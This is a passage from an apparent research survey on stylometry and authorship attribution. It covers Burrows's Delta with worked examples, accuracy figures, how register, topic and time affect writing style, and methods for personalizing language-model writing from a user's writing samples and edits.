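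Learned style embeddings replace hand-picked features with ones that a neural network learns. The network turns each text into a list of numbers, and training adjusts it so that texts by the same author get similar lists. Zhu and Jurgens edited reviews to see what their network had learned. Putting a review entirely in lower case, changing "and" to "&" or deleting "I" each moved the numbers in a fairly consistent direction, and making more of the same change moved them further. The network had therefore learned to detect some of the habits that forensic linguists look for by hand.

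Word length, sentence length and vocabulary richness are among the oldest measures in the field, but Wang reports that they distinguish writers poorly in several comparisons. Wang also reports that the standard measures of richness change with the length of the text.

### Burrows's Delta by hand

In 2002, Burrows published a simple way to combine the frequencies of many common words into one distance between two texts. The method, called Delta, first converts each frequency to a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average in a reference collection. Delta is then the average difference between the two texts' z-scores, ignoring signs:

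$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| z_i(A) - z_i(B) \right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of words compared and $z_i(A)$ is the z-score of word $i$ in text $A$. Suppose either Nora or Felix wrote an unsigned letter, and the analyst compares just three words. The table gives invented frequencies per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets.

| | the | and | but |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in the reference collection | 60 | 30 | 5 |
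| Standard deviation | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Unsigned letter | 70 (+1) | 25 (−1) | 8 (+1.5) |
| Nora's known writing | 80 (+2) | 20 (−2) | 9 (+2) |
| Felix's known writing | 65 (+0.5) | 30 (0) | 4 (−0.5) |

The letter's distance from Nora is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.83, and its distance from Felix is (0.5 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.17, so Delta points to Nora. The raw frequencies would have pointed to Felix, because they differ from the letter's by a total of 14 for him and 16 for Nora. The z-scores reverse the result because "but" varies little from text to text, so a gap of four uses per 1,000 words is large.

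Delta can go wrong when a writer's habits follow the same pattern as the letter's but are more pronounced. If Nora's frequencies were 90, 15 and 14, her z-scores would be +3, −3 and +4.5, exactly three times the letter's. Her Delta would rise to 2.33, and the letter would be attributed to Felix. A later version, Cosine Delta, avoids this by treating each set of z-scores as an arrow and measuring the angle between the arrows. The angle between the letter's arrow and Nora's in this example is zero.

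In tests on novels that Nini describes, Evert and colleagues (2017) found that Cosine Delta identifies authors better than the original Delta. When they replaced every z-score with +1, 0 or −1, according to whether the word was more common than usual, about average or less common, the other versions of Delta became almost as good as Cosine Delta. They concluded that authors differ mainly in which words they use more or less than others do, rather than in how much.

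Real analyses use far more than three words, and most versions of Delta work best with the 1,000 to 2,000 most common. They also need enough text, because in a short sample one small change to a sentence could outweigh a lasting difference between two writers. If the unsigned letter were 250 words long, it would contain "but" twice, and a third "but" would raise the z-score from 1.5 to 3.5.

### How often identification succeeds

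Wang's survey gives very different estimates of how much text is needed to identify an author. Eder (2015) found that reliable attribution took about 5,000 words for novels in English and three other languages, and that more than 60% of attributions were wrong at 1,000 words. On a German benchmark, however, systems that verify whether two texts have the same author scored about 0.78 at 25 words and nearly 1.00 at 900 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and false matches. The 0.78 is only 0.11 higher than a system would score by always answering "same author" if half the pairs matched. Verification is also easier than finding the right author in a long list.

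The number of candidates affects accuracy as much as the amount of text does. In one corpus, three-character sequences identified the right author about 80% of the time with two candidates and about 11% of the time with 145. The result with 145 candidates is more impressive, because it is 16 times better than guessing, while the result with two is only 1.6 times better.

The field's best-known results are more than a decade old. By 2008, a system using a few hundred hand-picked features could identify the author among 50 candidates more than 90% of the time, given a few thousand words by each. In 2012, Narayanan and colleagues compared 100,000 bloggers on 1,188 features. Given three posts, their system ranked the right blogger first in 20% of cases, 20,000 times the rate expected from guessing. Accuracy improves when a system can leave some texts unattributed. In a 2013 study by Koppel and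 colleagues, a method picked the right author from 10,000 bloggers 46% of the time. When it could leave texts unattributed, 93% of its answers were right, but it correctly identified only 39% of all the texts. All these figures can fall steeply when the texts differ in topic, genre or date.

Zhu and Jurgens tested verification on people whose writing was not in the training data. Their best model correctly judged 82.9% of pairs of Amazon reviews and 73.0% of pairs of Reddit posts. On average, the model could tell a reviewer's text apart from those of 80% of other reviewers. They call the reviewers' writing quite distinctive, but the test set contained 64,248 people, so the model would have mistaken texts by nearly 13,000 of them for the average reviewer's own.

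Writers were also consistent. The similarity between a person's reviews and the average of those reviews was about 0.8, where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.4 for a random collection. Distinctiveness and consistency were almost unrelated, so a writer can be consistent without being distinctive. One of the least distinctive reviews was a tidy paragraph about Lego plates, and one of the most distinctive was a single breathless sentence about a poster, with no capitals or periods.

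The 0.8 overstates how similar a person's texts are, because the network was trained to find what stays the same across one person's reviews and ignore what changes. Its numbers therefore leave out much of the variation within each writer.

### Language models as identifiers and imitators

General-purpose language models can identify authors without special training. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) describes a 2024 method that uses the open model Llama 3 to estimate how likely a text is as a continuation of each candidate's writing. Given one sample from each of ten authors, the method was right about 85% of the time on film reviews and blogs. Results can depend heavily on the instructions. In another 2024 experiment, GPT-4 Turbo's score with ten candidates rose from 37% to 87% when the prompt listed which linguistic features to consider. The score fell to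 about 62% with 20 candidates.

Identifying an author in a large pool remains difficult. AuthBench, a 2026 benchmark described by Wang, contains 428,150 documents by 153,825 authors in ten languages and 66 genres. Of the 50 systems tested, the best at searching put the true author among its top five guesses only 25.8% of the time. The best at verification wrongly rejected 7.6% of true matches and wrongly accepted 7.6% of false ones. The gap between these results is smaller than it looks, because a verifier with that error rate would wrongly accept about 760 people in a pool of 10,000 candidates.

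Identifying writers may be difficult partly because people write in several styles. In *Consistent yet Contextual*, Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026) modeled 40,000 authors using Reddit comments, paragraphs from books, emails to mailing lists and Wikipedia contributions. Most current systems compare documents with each other or with an author's average. Yadav and colleagues instead grouped each author's documents into one to seven clusters, choosing the number that best fitted other documents by the same person. This improved identification with all six style measures they tried. One cluster was best for 21% of authors, two to four for 61%, and five or more for 18%.

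A cluster isn't necessarily a distinct style. If a writer's texts vary continuously from curt to chatty, but more of them are curt, two overlapping clusters may describe them better than one. Whether or not the clusters are distinct styles, the average of her writing may resemble few of her texts. A personal model fitted to that average would then describe few of them well, just as a population model can fit few individual readers.

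Language models have been less successful at imitating people than at identifying them. In a 2026 study by Zeng and Nini, GPT-4o imitated people's emails, text messages and social media posts, but the imitations did not get past established authorship verification systems. Some systems rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected texts by other people, because the model used a more varied vocabulary. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Mikros cites research on Japanese texts in which a newer model's writing was closer to human writing than GPT-4o's.

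Models are much better at removing a style. Malik and Awan (2026) had a language model rewrite blog posts heavily, which reduced the accuracy of a learned style embedding by 66.5 percentage points, while correcting the grammar with a conventional tool reduced it by 15 points. Much of what identifies a blogger therefore seems to be wording that can be changed while keeping roughly the same content.

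### Why an identifiable writer may still be mostly like everyone else

Suppose a program measures 2,000 features of every text. Lasting differences between authors account for 5% of the variance in each feature, and topic, occasion and chance account for the other 95%. To keep the calculation simple, suppose also that the features are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1.

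If two texts have different writers, their difference on one feature has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. If one person wrote both, her own contribution is the same in each and cancels out, which leaves 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.9. These variances are also the average squared differences. The squared difference for a pair has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$ times its average, so the gap of 0.1 between the two averages is almost undetectable from a single feature. The AUC from one feature is 0.51.

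Summing the squared differences over all 2,000 features changes this, because the gap between the averages grows in proportion to the number of features, while the standard deviations grow only with the square root of that number.

| | Same author | Different authors |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared difference, one feature | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation, one feature | 2.69 | 2.83 |
| Average sum, 2,000 features | 3,800 | 4,000 |
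| Standard deviation of the sum | 120 | 126 |

The AUC is the probability that a random different-author pair has a larger sum than a random same-author pair. The difference between the two sums averages 200 and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{120^2 + 126^2} \approx 174$. Therefore

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{200}{174}\right) \approx 0.87$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. With 100 features the AUC would be 0.60, and with 8,000 it would be 0.99. The author accounts for 5% of the variance in every case.

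The individual share can't be calculated from the AUC alone, because twenty features, each with about 40% of its variance due to the author, would also give an AUC of about 0.87. Features in real texts are correlated, so 2,000 of them contain less information than 2,000 independent ones, but a trained system can give more weight to the features on which authors differ most.

Changing how the program compares texts would raise the AUC from 0.87 to 0.94 with the same features and writers. Instead of squaring the differences between two texts, the program would measure each feature from its average, multiply the two texts' values, and add up the products. Squared differences include noise from how unusual each text is on its own, and products avoid some of it. This may partly explain why Cosine Delta, which also uses products, works better than the original Delta.

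Wang describes a case of this in learned embeddings. Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained models from the same starting point on the same data, changing only how the models compared texts. One model scored 0.12 at finding the right match among its top 20 results, and another scored 0.50. The individual share of the variation in those texts was the same for both models.

A larger sample of someone's writing makes her easier to identify for the same reason that more raters make an average more reliable. If the author accounts for 5% of the variance in one text, she accounts for 51% of the variance in the average of 20 texts, because the other variation partly cancels out. But her next text is a single text, so even a personal model given her long-run average on every feature would predict that text's features with a typical error only 2.5% smaller than that of a model that used the average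 for all writers.

Labov and Coulthard could therefore both be right. People may differ too little on any one feature for a linguist to care, while a person's whole set of habits may still be unlike anyone else's.

A preference that explains only a small share of the variance can still matter to the writer, who may hate being made to say "utilize". But the habits that identify people are not necessarily the ones they care about. Wang describes another 2026 study, in which Baumler and colleagues had people edit drafts by a language model. The editing brought the drafts closer to the writers' unassisted work, as measured by a learned style embedding, but this similarity correlated only weakly (0.24) with how personal the writers felt the text was.

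## Separating the writer from topic, genre and date

A style profile reflects the topic, audience and date of whatever texts were collected, as well as the writer's habits. Wang gives the example of a writer whose available texts are mostly about theater. The profile will contain the letters "th" unusually often, and a program that uses it will tend to attribute other people's texts about theater or theory to this writer. If the writer is a theater critic, a personal model trained on the same texts could similarly write their emails in the style of reviews.

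Counting only common words doesn't remove the effect of topic. Wang describes a 2007 study by Mikros and Argiri of two Greek journalists who both wrote about culture and politics, in which topic affected the frequencies of four out of ten common function words. The journalist with the longer sentences on culture had the shorter ones on politics, so a program that learned sentence length from one topic would have picked the wrong person on the other. But the journalists also differed in ways that didn't depend on topic. When Mikros and Argiri kept only 22 topic-neutral measures, a program could no longer tell culture from politics (its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 49%), but it still identified the journalist 93% of the time, down from 96%.

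### Tests that hold the circumstances constant

Researchers have three main ways to find out whether a program has learned the writer or the circumstances. They can follow the same people across genres, compare different people in the same conversation, or have everyone write up the same content. Wang's survey collects results from tests of this kind:

| Easier test | Harder test | Measure | Easier | Harder |
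|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors keep to their usual fan fiction domain | Authors switch domains | Accuracy | 100% | 44.6% |
| 21 students, unseen topic | Same students, unseen genre | Accuracy | 94% | 82% |
| Five English authors, prose only | Same authors, prose against plays | Accuracy | 96% | 77% |
| Reddit posts, different authors from anywhere | Different authors from one conversation | AUC | 0.79 | 0.58 |

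The steepest fall comes from an experiment by Bischoff and colleagues (2020), with a program that counted three-character sequences. The experiment switched topics between authors. If one author wrote only about Hogwarts in the training texts and another only about Star Trek, for example, they would trade subjects in the test, so topic would point to the wrong author every time. The result shows how heavily the program relied on topic, but it exaggerates the loss to expect when people simply move on to new subjects. Another type of program lost 31.5 points in the full switch, but less than four when the training texts included a few examples of the reverse pairing and placeholders hid the less common words.

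In Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues' 2009 study, the 21 students each wrote in six genres on six assigned topics. A new genre reduced accuracy more than a new topic did, but guessing would have been right only about 5% of the time, so most of what identified these students persisted through both changes. The 82% may be a little high, because students probably took the same side of a question in an essay and in a chat, and a program could recognize the opinion. The program had also seen each student in five other genres, whereas a developer may have only a person's emails. Wang adds that three of the most cited studies of topic used this same collection, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

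In the Reddit experiment, Wegmann and colleagues (2022) took each pair of posts by different authors from the same conversation, so that a model couldn't tell the authors apart by topic. The model scored 0.58, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. But it had been trained on pairs with no control for topic, so its low score reflects how little it had learned about style rather than how little the writers differed. Controlling for topic can also remove something personal, because what people like to talk about is often a lasting fact about them, though few would want a model to add their favorite topics to their letters.

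For the third design, Barlow and Nini (2025) had 18 people summarize the same text twice, thirty days apart. Each person's two summaries shared at least one sequence of seven to nine characters that appeared in nobody else's. This is impressive only if summaries by two different people seldom share a sequence that nobody else used, which may not be the case, since any two summaries contain many sequences that could match. Barlow and Nini see individuality in the combination of many ordinary constructions rather than in isolated phrases.

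Sawatphol and colleagues (2024) found that a model using only content words reached an AUC of 0.95 on a benchmark meant to test verification across topics, so the benchmark had not removed topic as a clue to authorship. Topic can also keep identification accurate after the style has changed. The heavy rewriting that made bloggers so much harder to identify made no significant difference for a set of Reuters journalists, probably because each journalist covered a fixed beat.

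### Register or idiolect

Grieve (2023), in *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis*, argues that stylometry mostly detects differences in register, meaning what people are doing when they write. Two people may differ in this way even when they write about the same topic in the same newspaper. People use more past-tense verbs when they tell stories, for example, because the events are over. Many forensic linguists instead think of an idiolect as a dialect with one speaker. Linguists who study dialects count how often each speaker chooses each of several ways to say the same thing, such as "trunk" or "boot". Stylometry counts how often "the", "of" or "it" occurs per thousand words, and register explains these counts better than dialect does because these words have no obvious alternatives.

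Grieve tested this on 260 columns from the *Daily Telegraph*, 130 by William Hague, a former leader of Britain's Conservative Party, and 130 by Charles Moore, a former editor of the paper. The two men are close in age and have similar backgrounds and politics, so their dialects should differ little. Grieve measured the rates of the 50 most common function words and gave each column a score from the combination of rates that best captured how the columns varied. The calculation didn't use information about who wrote each column, yet 94.6% of Hague's columns scored above zero and 91.5% of Moore's scored below. He then did much the same with 66 grammatical features that researchers use to study register, and these separated the two columnists slightly better.

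In the grammatical analysis, Moore used more past-tense verbs, third-person pronouns and verbs like "say", while Hague used more abstract nouns, prepositional phrases and instances of "will" and "would". Moore tended to tell stories, and Hague tended to set out arguments. The columns' scores in the grammatical and function-word analyses had an absolute correlation of 0.90, so the function words reflected the same difference. Some correlation was inevitable because the analyses share some words, such as "was", which is a past-tense verb, and "will", which can mark a prediction. But the result shows that a standard stylometric analysis can separate two people by what they are doing in a text.

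Grieve's analysis doesn't show why Moore tells stories. If Moore also tells them in letters and speeches, then storytelling is a lasting habit of his, and someone who believes in idiolects can accept the whole analysis. If he tells them only in columns, or only because his subjects that year called for it, a model of Moore should not put stories in everything it writes. We can't tell which is true from the columns alone, and Grieve says that researchers still need to study how individual authors vary their register. He also accepts that personal dialects may exist. Moore used "which" as a relative pronoun 66 times and Hague used it 9 times, and Moore could easily make the same choice in any genre.

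The two accounts are closer than they first appear. Grieve points out that Bernard Bloch, who introduced the term "idiolect" in 1948, limited it to how one speaker talks to one other person at one time. In that sense everyone has many idiolects. Mollin drew on both accounts when she filtered Tony Blair's favorite phrases. She compared each phrase with its synonyms, as a dialect researcher would, and checked that his job couldn't explain his use of it.

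Translations provide some of the best evidence for Grieve's view. Wang cites Rybicki's (2012) finding that Burrows's Delta, applied to a translated novel, usually identifies the original author rather than the translator. The translator chose every "the" and "but", so Delta can't be detecting the author's habits in choosing those words. It may be detecting decisions that survive translation, such as how much of the book is dialogue and how often the narrator describes a room, though translators also carry over some of the author's sentence structure.

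### One person in seven registers

Gracheva (2023), in *Linguistic Variation Across Texts*, measured how much of a person's style persists from one register to another. Her 112 participants each produced an essay, an email, a text message, a business memo, a picture description and an interview, and 64 of them also wrote an evaluation of their university campus. She summarized the grammar of these texts with four dimensions and calculated how much of the variance on each was due to register and how much to the person.

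| Dimension | Register | Person | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative elaboration or dense information | 76% | 1% | 23% |
| Abstract or concrete | 79.4% | 0.3% | 20% |
| Describing others or talking about oneself | 77% | 0.5% | 22.5% |
| Reporting what people say and think | 38.3% | 0.5% | 61% |

Age and gender explained almost none of the variation. Even after the effect of register is removed, the individual writer accounts for only about 1% to 4% of the remaining variation. Shares this small can still be enough to identify a writer, but they seem to leave very little for a personal model to learn.

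The figures probably understate individual style. Gracheva identified features that rise and fall together across the whole collection, and because the collection ranges from text messages to interviews, those features will mostly reflect register. One dimension includes the number of words in the text. Together, the four dimensions account for 21% of the variance in the features she measured, and personal habits may be more prominent in the other 79%.

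The person column also counts only departures from the norm that someone makes in every register. Suppose the people in an office average 14 words per sentence in emails and 22 in reports, while one woman averages 10 and 26. Her overall average is 18, the same as the office's, so the person column would show no effect for her. Yet she reliably writes shorter sentences than her colleagues in emails and longer ones in reports, and a model given this information could imitate her better in both. In Gracheva's table, such habits would be part of the remainder. Because each person produced only one text per register, we can't separate these habits from chance, just as we can't separate personal taste from noise when each reader rates a text once.

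### The same writers across genres

In *When Writing Style Drifts*, Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) followed a much larger group of writers across genres. They built AVShift, a benchmark for authorship verification with more than 150,000 pairs of texts from a German fan fiction site. Many people on the site post stories, reviews of other people's stories and forum messages. To limit clues from topic, the researchers paired two stories by the same person only if they came from different works, two reviews only if they were of different stories, and two forum posts only if they came from different threads.

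Stories are much longer than reviews, so Kiefer and colleagues also made a version in which every document had 500 words and every kind of pair had the same amount of data. These are the best F1 scores:

| Texts in the pair | Full data | Equal length and data size |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviews | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Two stories | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Two forum posts | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| A review and a forum post | 0.77 | 0.67–0.68 |

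With length and data size equalized, the other two combinations of genres also had F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.68. Half of the pairs in AVShift have the same author, so a system that always answered "same author" would score 0.67. A system that found two thirds of the same-author pairs, and was right in two thirds of its "same author" answers, would get the same score. The F1 score alone therefore doesn't show that these systems learned anything that holds across genres.

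The 0.77 on the full data is better evidence that something about a writer's style carries over between genres. It came from a language model trained on all the genres and genre pairs together, which did better on each cross-genre test than models trained only on that pair of genres. Kiefer and colleagues mainly attribute the low scores in the equalized version to its smaller training sets. On an English benchmark, their best system scored about 0.87 at matching news articles to tweets by the same author, though this is easier when journalists tweet about the stories they cover.

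To find out which habits survive a change of genre, Kiefer and colleagues gave each of more than 4,000 features a stability score:

$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}}{\sigma_{\text{between}}}$$

$\sigma_{\text{within}}$ is how much the feature varies when one author changes genre, and $\sigma_{\text{between}}$ is how much it varies from author to author. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A feature that never changed with genre would score 1, and one that varied as much within authors as between them would score 0. The average was 0.22 across all three genres and −0.06 between reviews and stories. Each score combines all of an author's texts in a genre, which averages out much of the chance variation, so a single text would be a less reliable guide.

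The least stable features fit Grieve's argument well. Most of the bottom thirty are fragments of German past-tense verbs or of the word "er" ("he"), the same kinds of feature that separated Moore from Hague. A person's use of these features changes a great deal when they switch from reviewing stories to writing one, so they are a poor basis for a profile that has to work in both genres. The most stable features include pairs of common words and repeated exclamation marks, but the list depends on which genres are compared. Of the hundred most stable features for one pair of genres, only 5% to 27% were also in the top hundred for another pair.

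### Drift over the years

A person's style also changes with time. Kiefer and colleagues sorted pairs of texts by the time between them, up to ten years. They gave the different-author pairs the same gaps, so that a system couldn't use the dates as a clue. For reviews, F1 fell from 0.90 when the texts were less than a year apart to 0.69 when they were nine to ten years apart, barely above the score for always answering "same author". For stories and forum posts, F1 started lower and fell by about 0.08.

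Some of this loss may have causes other than a change in style. After ten years a reviewer has probably moved on to different fictional worlds, and only people who stayed on the site that long can contribute a ten-year pair. Many fan fiction writers also start young, and their writing may change faster than an older adult's. Wang describes a study by Cafiero and colleagues (2025) in which six established nineteenth-century French novelists also drifted but stayed recognizable. The system gave true matches an average probability of 0.949 for books at most a year apart and 0.811 for books fifteen years apart.

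Drift could mean that people become more erratic, that they add a new style to their old ones or that their existing styles shift. Yadav and colleagues tested all three possibilities on Reddit comments, emails to mailing lists and contributions to Wikipedia. Models trained on a person's early texts became worse at recognizing later ones, with a sharp drop in the first two years. But models trained on later texts recognized other texts from the same period as well as early models recognized early texts, and the average number of styles per person hardly changed. People's styles seem to shift without becoming more erratic or more numerous. If so, a personal model trained on old texts will go out of date, but retraining it on recent ones should restore its accuracy.

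Kiefer and colleagues found no measurable effect of AI writing tools blurring the differences between writers. Overall, it was no harder to verify the authorship of texts from 2023 to 2025 than of earlier texts, and forum posts were easiest to verify in this period. However, AVShift doesn't record who used AI, and fan fiction communities have reservations about it, so the result may not apply where people use AI heavily, such as in offices.

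### Writers with several styles

If people change their habits from one register to another, a model can represent each person by several styles instead of one average. The clusters that Yadav and colleagues fitted to each author form what statisticians call a Gaussian mixture model:

$$p(x \mid a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_{ak}\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_{ak}, \Sigma_{ak})$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that describes a text's style, and $p(x \mid a)$ is how likely author $a$ is to produce such a text. Each of the author's $K$ styles has a center $\mu_{ak}$, a spread $\Sigma_{ak}$ and a weight $\pi_{ak}$, the share of the author's texts written in that style.

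To check whether these clusters were just the topics a person writes about, Yadav and colleagues trained models on a person's comments in some Reddit communities and tested them on comments in others. The true author was among the top eight guesses 68.4% of the time, compared with 75.1% when training and test comments came from the same communities. Most of the identifying information therefore carried over to new communities, though people who posted in many communities were harder to identify than those who posted in few.

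People on mailing lists were slightly easier to identify when they replied to someone, and they didn't move toward that person's style. Novelists wrote least like themselves at the beginnings and ends of their books, where more of the wording probably follows convention.

On Wikipedia, the people who were easiest to recognize in articles were the hardest to recognize on the pages where editors discuss those articles. Yadav and colleagues conclude that consistency in one genre doesn't guarantee consistency in another. The sampling may have contributed, because each person's training texts reflected their own mix of genres. If someone mostly edited articles, the model had few of their discussions to learn from.

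A mixture model is also limited as a guide for writing in someone's name, because its weights don't depend on the situation. If 80% of a woman's texts are curt replies, the model gives her next text an 80% chance of being curt, even if it is a letter of condolence. Fixed weights are reasonable for identifying an author, but the kind of text a writing assistant has to produce is usually known, and the style should depend on it.

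### What a personal model should aim at

For a single feature, such as sentence length, the influences on a text can be written as a sum:

$$x = m_g + s + h_i + d_{ig} + e$$

Here $m_g$ is the norm for register $g$, $s$ is the effect of the topic, $h_i$ is the habit that writer $i$ carries into every register, $d_{ig}$ is the writer's further departure in register $g$, and $e$ is chance. A stable target for the writer's next email is $h_i + d_{ig}$, and we estimate it from recent emails because both terms can drift. For the woman with terse emails and long-winded reports, $h_i$ is zero, while $d_{ig}$ is −4 words in emails and +4 in reports.

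To estimate this target, a developer needs several texts by the person in the same register, and texts by other people in that register for comparison. The texts should cover several topics. In an experiment by Sapkota and colleagues (2014) that Wang describes, programs trained on four documents per author had to identify who wrote documents on a new topic. Programs trained on several topics did better than those trained on one in all 24 comparisons. In one genre, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.4% with no additional data. The developer should then test the model on later texts about new subjects, and check that it can distinguish the person from others in the same conversation.

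When somebody asks for help with a kind of text they have never written, such as a first grant application, a developer can estimate only $h_i$. Gracheva's results suggest that $h_i$ is small for broad features of grammar, so the model should mostly follow the conventions of grant applications and keep the few habits that appear in all the person's other writing.

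## Testing whether writing samples and stated wishes predict preferences

Most office workers have years of old email, and anyone can answer a short questionnaire, but few people will judge hundreds of pairs of texts. Writing samples and questionnaires would be very useful if they could replace those judgments, but a person's writing habits may not match their preferences.

A researcher has people choose between texts, then predicts their choices from their writing samples or stated wishes alone. The predictions have to be more accurate than those of a population model and those made with another person's sample. Suppose a population model predicts 65% of a woman's choices, the same model with her emails in its prompt predicts 68%, and with a stranger's emails it predicts 67%. Two of the three added points come from seeing how people write emails, and only one comes from knowing how she writes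 them. The stranger should have a similar job and write in the same register, or the last point might reflect her occupation. The same check works for questionnaires if the researcher swaps people's answers.

### Drafts that feel like one's own

Text that a model writes in someone's name can aim to match the person's writing on some measure of style or to feel authentic to the person. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that stylistic match and perceived authenticity can differ widely. The 81 participants picked six tasks in which they cared about sounding like themselves, such as writing wedding vows or an apology. They wrote two texts without help. For other tasks, a language model turned their notes into a draft of about 150 words, which they edited to sound like themselves.

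The researchers compared the texts using a learned style embedding, which did detect individual style. Given one of a person's two unassisted texts, it picked the other from 81 candidates 45% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. The differences below are in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Editing made drafts more like the person's unassisted writing | 0.55 |
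| Editing made drafts less like the language model's writing | 0.41 |
| Edited drafts were closer to the model's writing than to the person's own | 1.43 |
| Edited drafts were closer to other people's edited drafts than to the person's own writing | 1.14 |
| People rated their unassisted writing as more representative of their style than their edited drafts | 0.01 |

People's edits moved the drafts toward their own styles but left them much closer to the model's. Yet people rated the edited drafts just as representative of their own style as the texts they had written alone.

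The gap of 1.43 may exaggerate how much of the model's style remained. One person's texts vary more than a language model's, so a draft exactly halfway between the two average styles would tend to be closer to any particular text by the model than to one by the person. The person's unassisted texts were also for different tasks from the edited ones, though the researchers matched the model's texts to the same tasks.

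The ratings have problems too. Participants had heard that a bonus depended on keeping their style consistent, which gave them a reason to say that the edited drafts sounded like them. They had also just spent time on those drafts, which may have made them more likely to accept the drafts as their own. Wu's participants accepted even choices they had never made. But people may not care about many of the features that an embedding detects. Some of the edits that made drafts more like a person's own writing added apparent typos and unusual punctuation. A model trained to maximize measured similarity would learn to reproduce people's typos, which they probably wouldn't want.

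How authentic a text felt to a person correlated at 0.77 with how willing they were to use it, though the same person rated both. Measured similarity correlated with felt authenticity at only 0.24, so it is a poor substitute for asking the writer. If that correlation also held among ten drafts of one letter, choosing the draft with the highest measured similarity would raise felt authenticity by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, while letting the person choose would raise it by about 1.5.

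A recipient who has read thousands of the writer's messages may still notice a phrase in the wedding vows that the writer overlooked. Baumler and colleagues did not test recipients. For future writing in which style matters, 58 of the 81 participants preferred to edit a model's draft, 20 preferred to write alone, and three preferred to use the draft unedited.

### Whether people prefer text in their own style

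Baumler and colleagues asked people about texts meant to represent them, which is a different question from whether people like to read text that resembles their own. Most of the available evidence on the second question comes from conversation. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) cites findings that users trusted a voice assistant more when it matched their conversational style, and that multilingual users preferred a chatbot that mixed languages as they did. *Mirroring to Build Trust in Digital Assistants* (2019) describes an experiment on whether chatty people prefer a chatty assistant. Participants answered a questionnaire about their chattiness, then used an assistant operated by a hidden person. Even a strong preference for a matching assistant would not show that chatty people also prefer a chatty style in novels.

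Liking someone can also lead a person to match their style. *The influence of firm's feedbacks on user-generated content's linguistic style matching* cites research in which people preferred to date those with a similar language style. But it notes that people adapt their style to whoever they are talking to, so two people who get along may come to sound alike. A finished book's style can't change to suit its reader in this way.

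Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people's writing style predicts what they like to read. A direct test would collect readers' writing, have them choose between texts by strangers, and check whether each reader's own writing predicts those choices better than a population model or another reader's writing does. The LiteraryTaste dataset records readers' choices without including their writing, and the large stylometric datasets lack data on preferences. The test wouldn't need to be very large. If predictions from a reader's own writing and from another reader's writing differed on a fifth of pairs, 60 readers judging 100 pairs each would give the difference in accuracy a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, or somewhat more if readers vary in how predictable they are.

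The closest published test measures similarity in meaning and mostly ignores style. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed the chatbot ratings in PRISM, starting with a population model that already used each response's similarity to texts by other participants. Adding the response's similarity to the person's own statement of how an AI should behave raised accuracy by 0.06 percentage points (95% interval −0.01 to 0.13). This suggests that people did not noticeably favor responses whose content resembled their stated wishes.

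### Learning from edits, with simulated users

When someone edits a draft, she gives a sample of her writing and shows what she disliked. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRELUDE, a framework for learning from such edits, and a method called CIPHER. The assistant writes a draft and the user edits it. If the edits are more than minimal, a language model writes a short description of a preference that would explain them, such as "bullet points, brief". CIPHER stores this description with a list of numbers that represents the document. For the next document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt.

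Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on a user simulated by GPT-4, with a fixed preference for each type of document. For example, this user wanted bullet points for encyclopedia pages and questions and answers for film reviews. Over 200 documents, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. Giving the assistant the true preferences reduced editing by 86% for summaries and 94% for emails. Two methods that learned a single description for all types of document increased editing of summaries by at least 20%. The simulated user was designed to have sharply different preferences for different types of document, but real people's habits also vary between registers.

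Edits are imperfect evidence of a user's preferences because the draft influences what the user writes. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of PRELUDE, and adds that some of PRELUDE's preset preferences, such as "clear", match what a language model does anyway. The paper's own method, PROSE, uses texts that the user wrote without seeing a draft. A language model attempts the same task, compares its attempt with the user's text, revises its description of the user's preferences and tries again, up to five times. It then splits the description into parts and discards those that the user's other texts don't support.

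The PROSE experiments used GPT-4o to simulate users. On a scale where 0 is the result with no information about the user and 100 is the result with the true preferences, CIPHER scored 40 and PROSE scored 73. Putting the user's samples directly into the prompt scored 84, and combining the samples with PROSE scored 88. With GPT-4o as the assistant, however, PROSE and the samples did about equally well. A description is easier for a user to read and correct, but on average it lost information that the samples contained.

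A system might also guess simulated users' preferences from stereotypes. *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) avoided this by assigning style preferences unrelated to the users' other attributes. Personalization proved difficult. Retrieving material from the user's history helped only the stronger of two language models, and one method of optimizing prompts did not significantly improve results. A third approach was more reliable.

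### Learning from edits and samples, with real people

CIPHER and PROSE were also tested with small groups of people, but not on those people's own preferences. Seven people compared CIPHER's summaries with those of an assistant that had past edits in its prompt. They preferred CIPHER's in 73% of pairs, but they were judging quality. Three others edited summaries to fit a preference the researchers had given them. Sixteen people compared PROSE's texts, again judging them against preset preferences. These tests show that people can see the difference the methods make, but not that the methods can learn what a real person wants.

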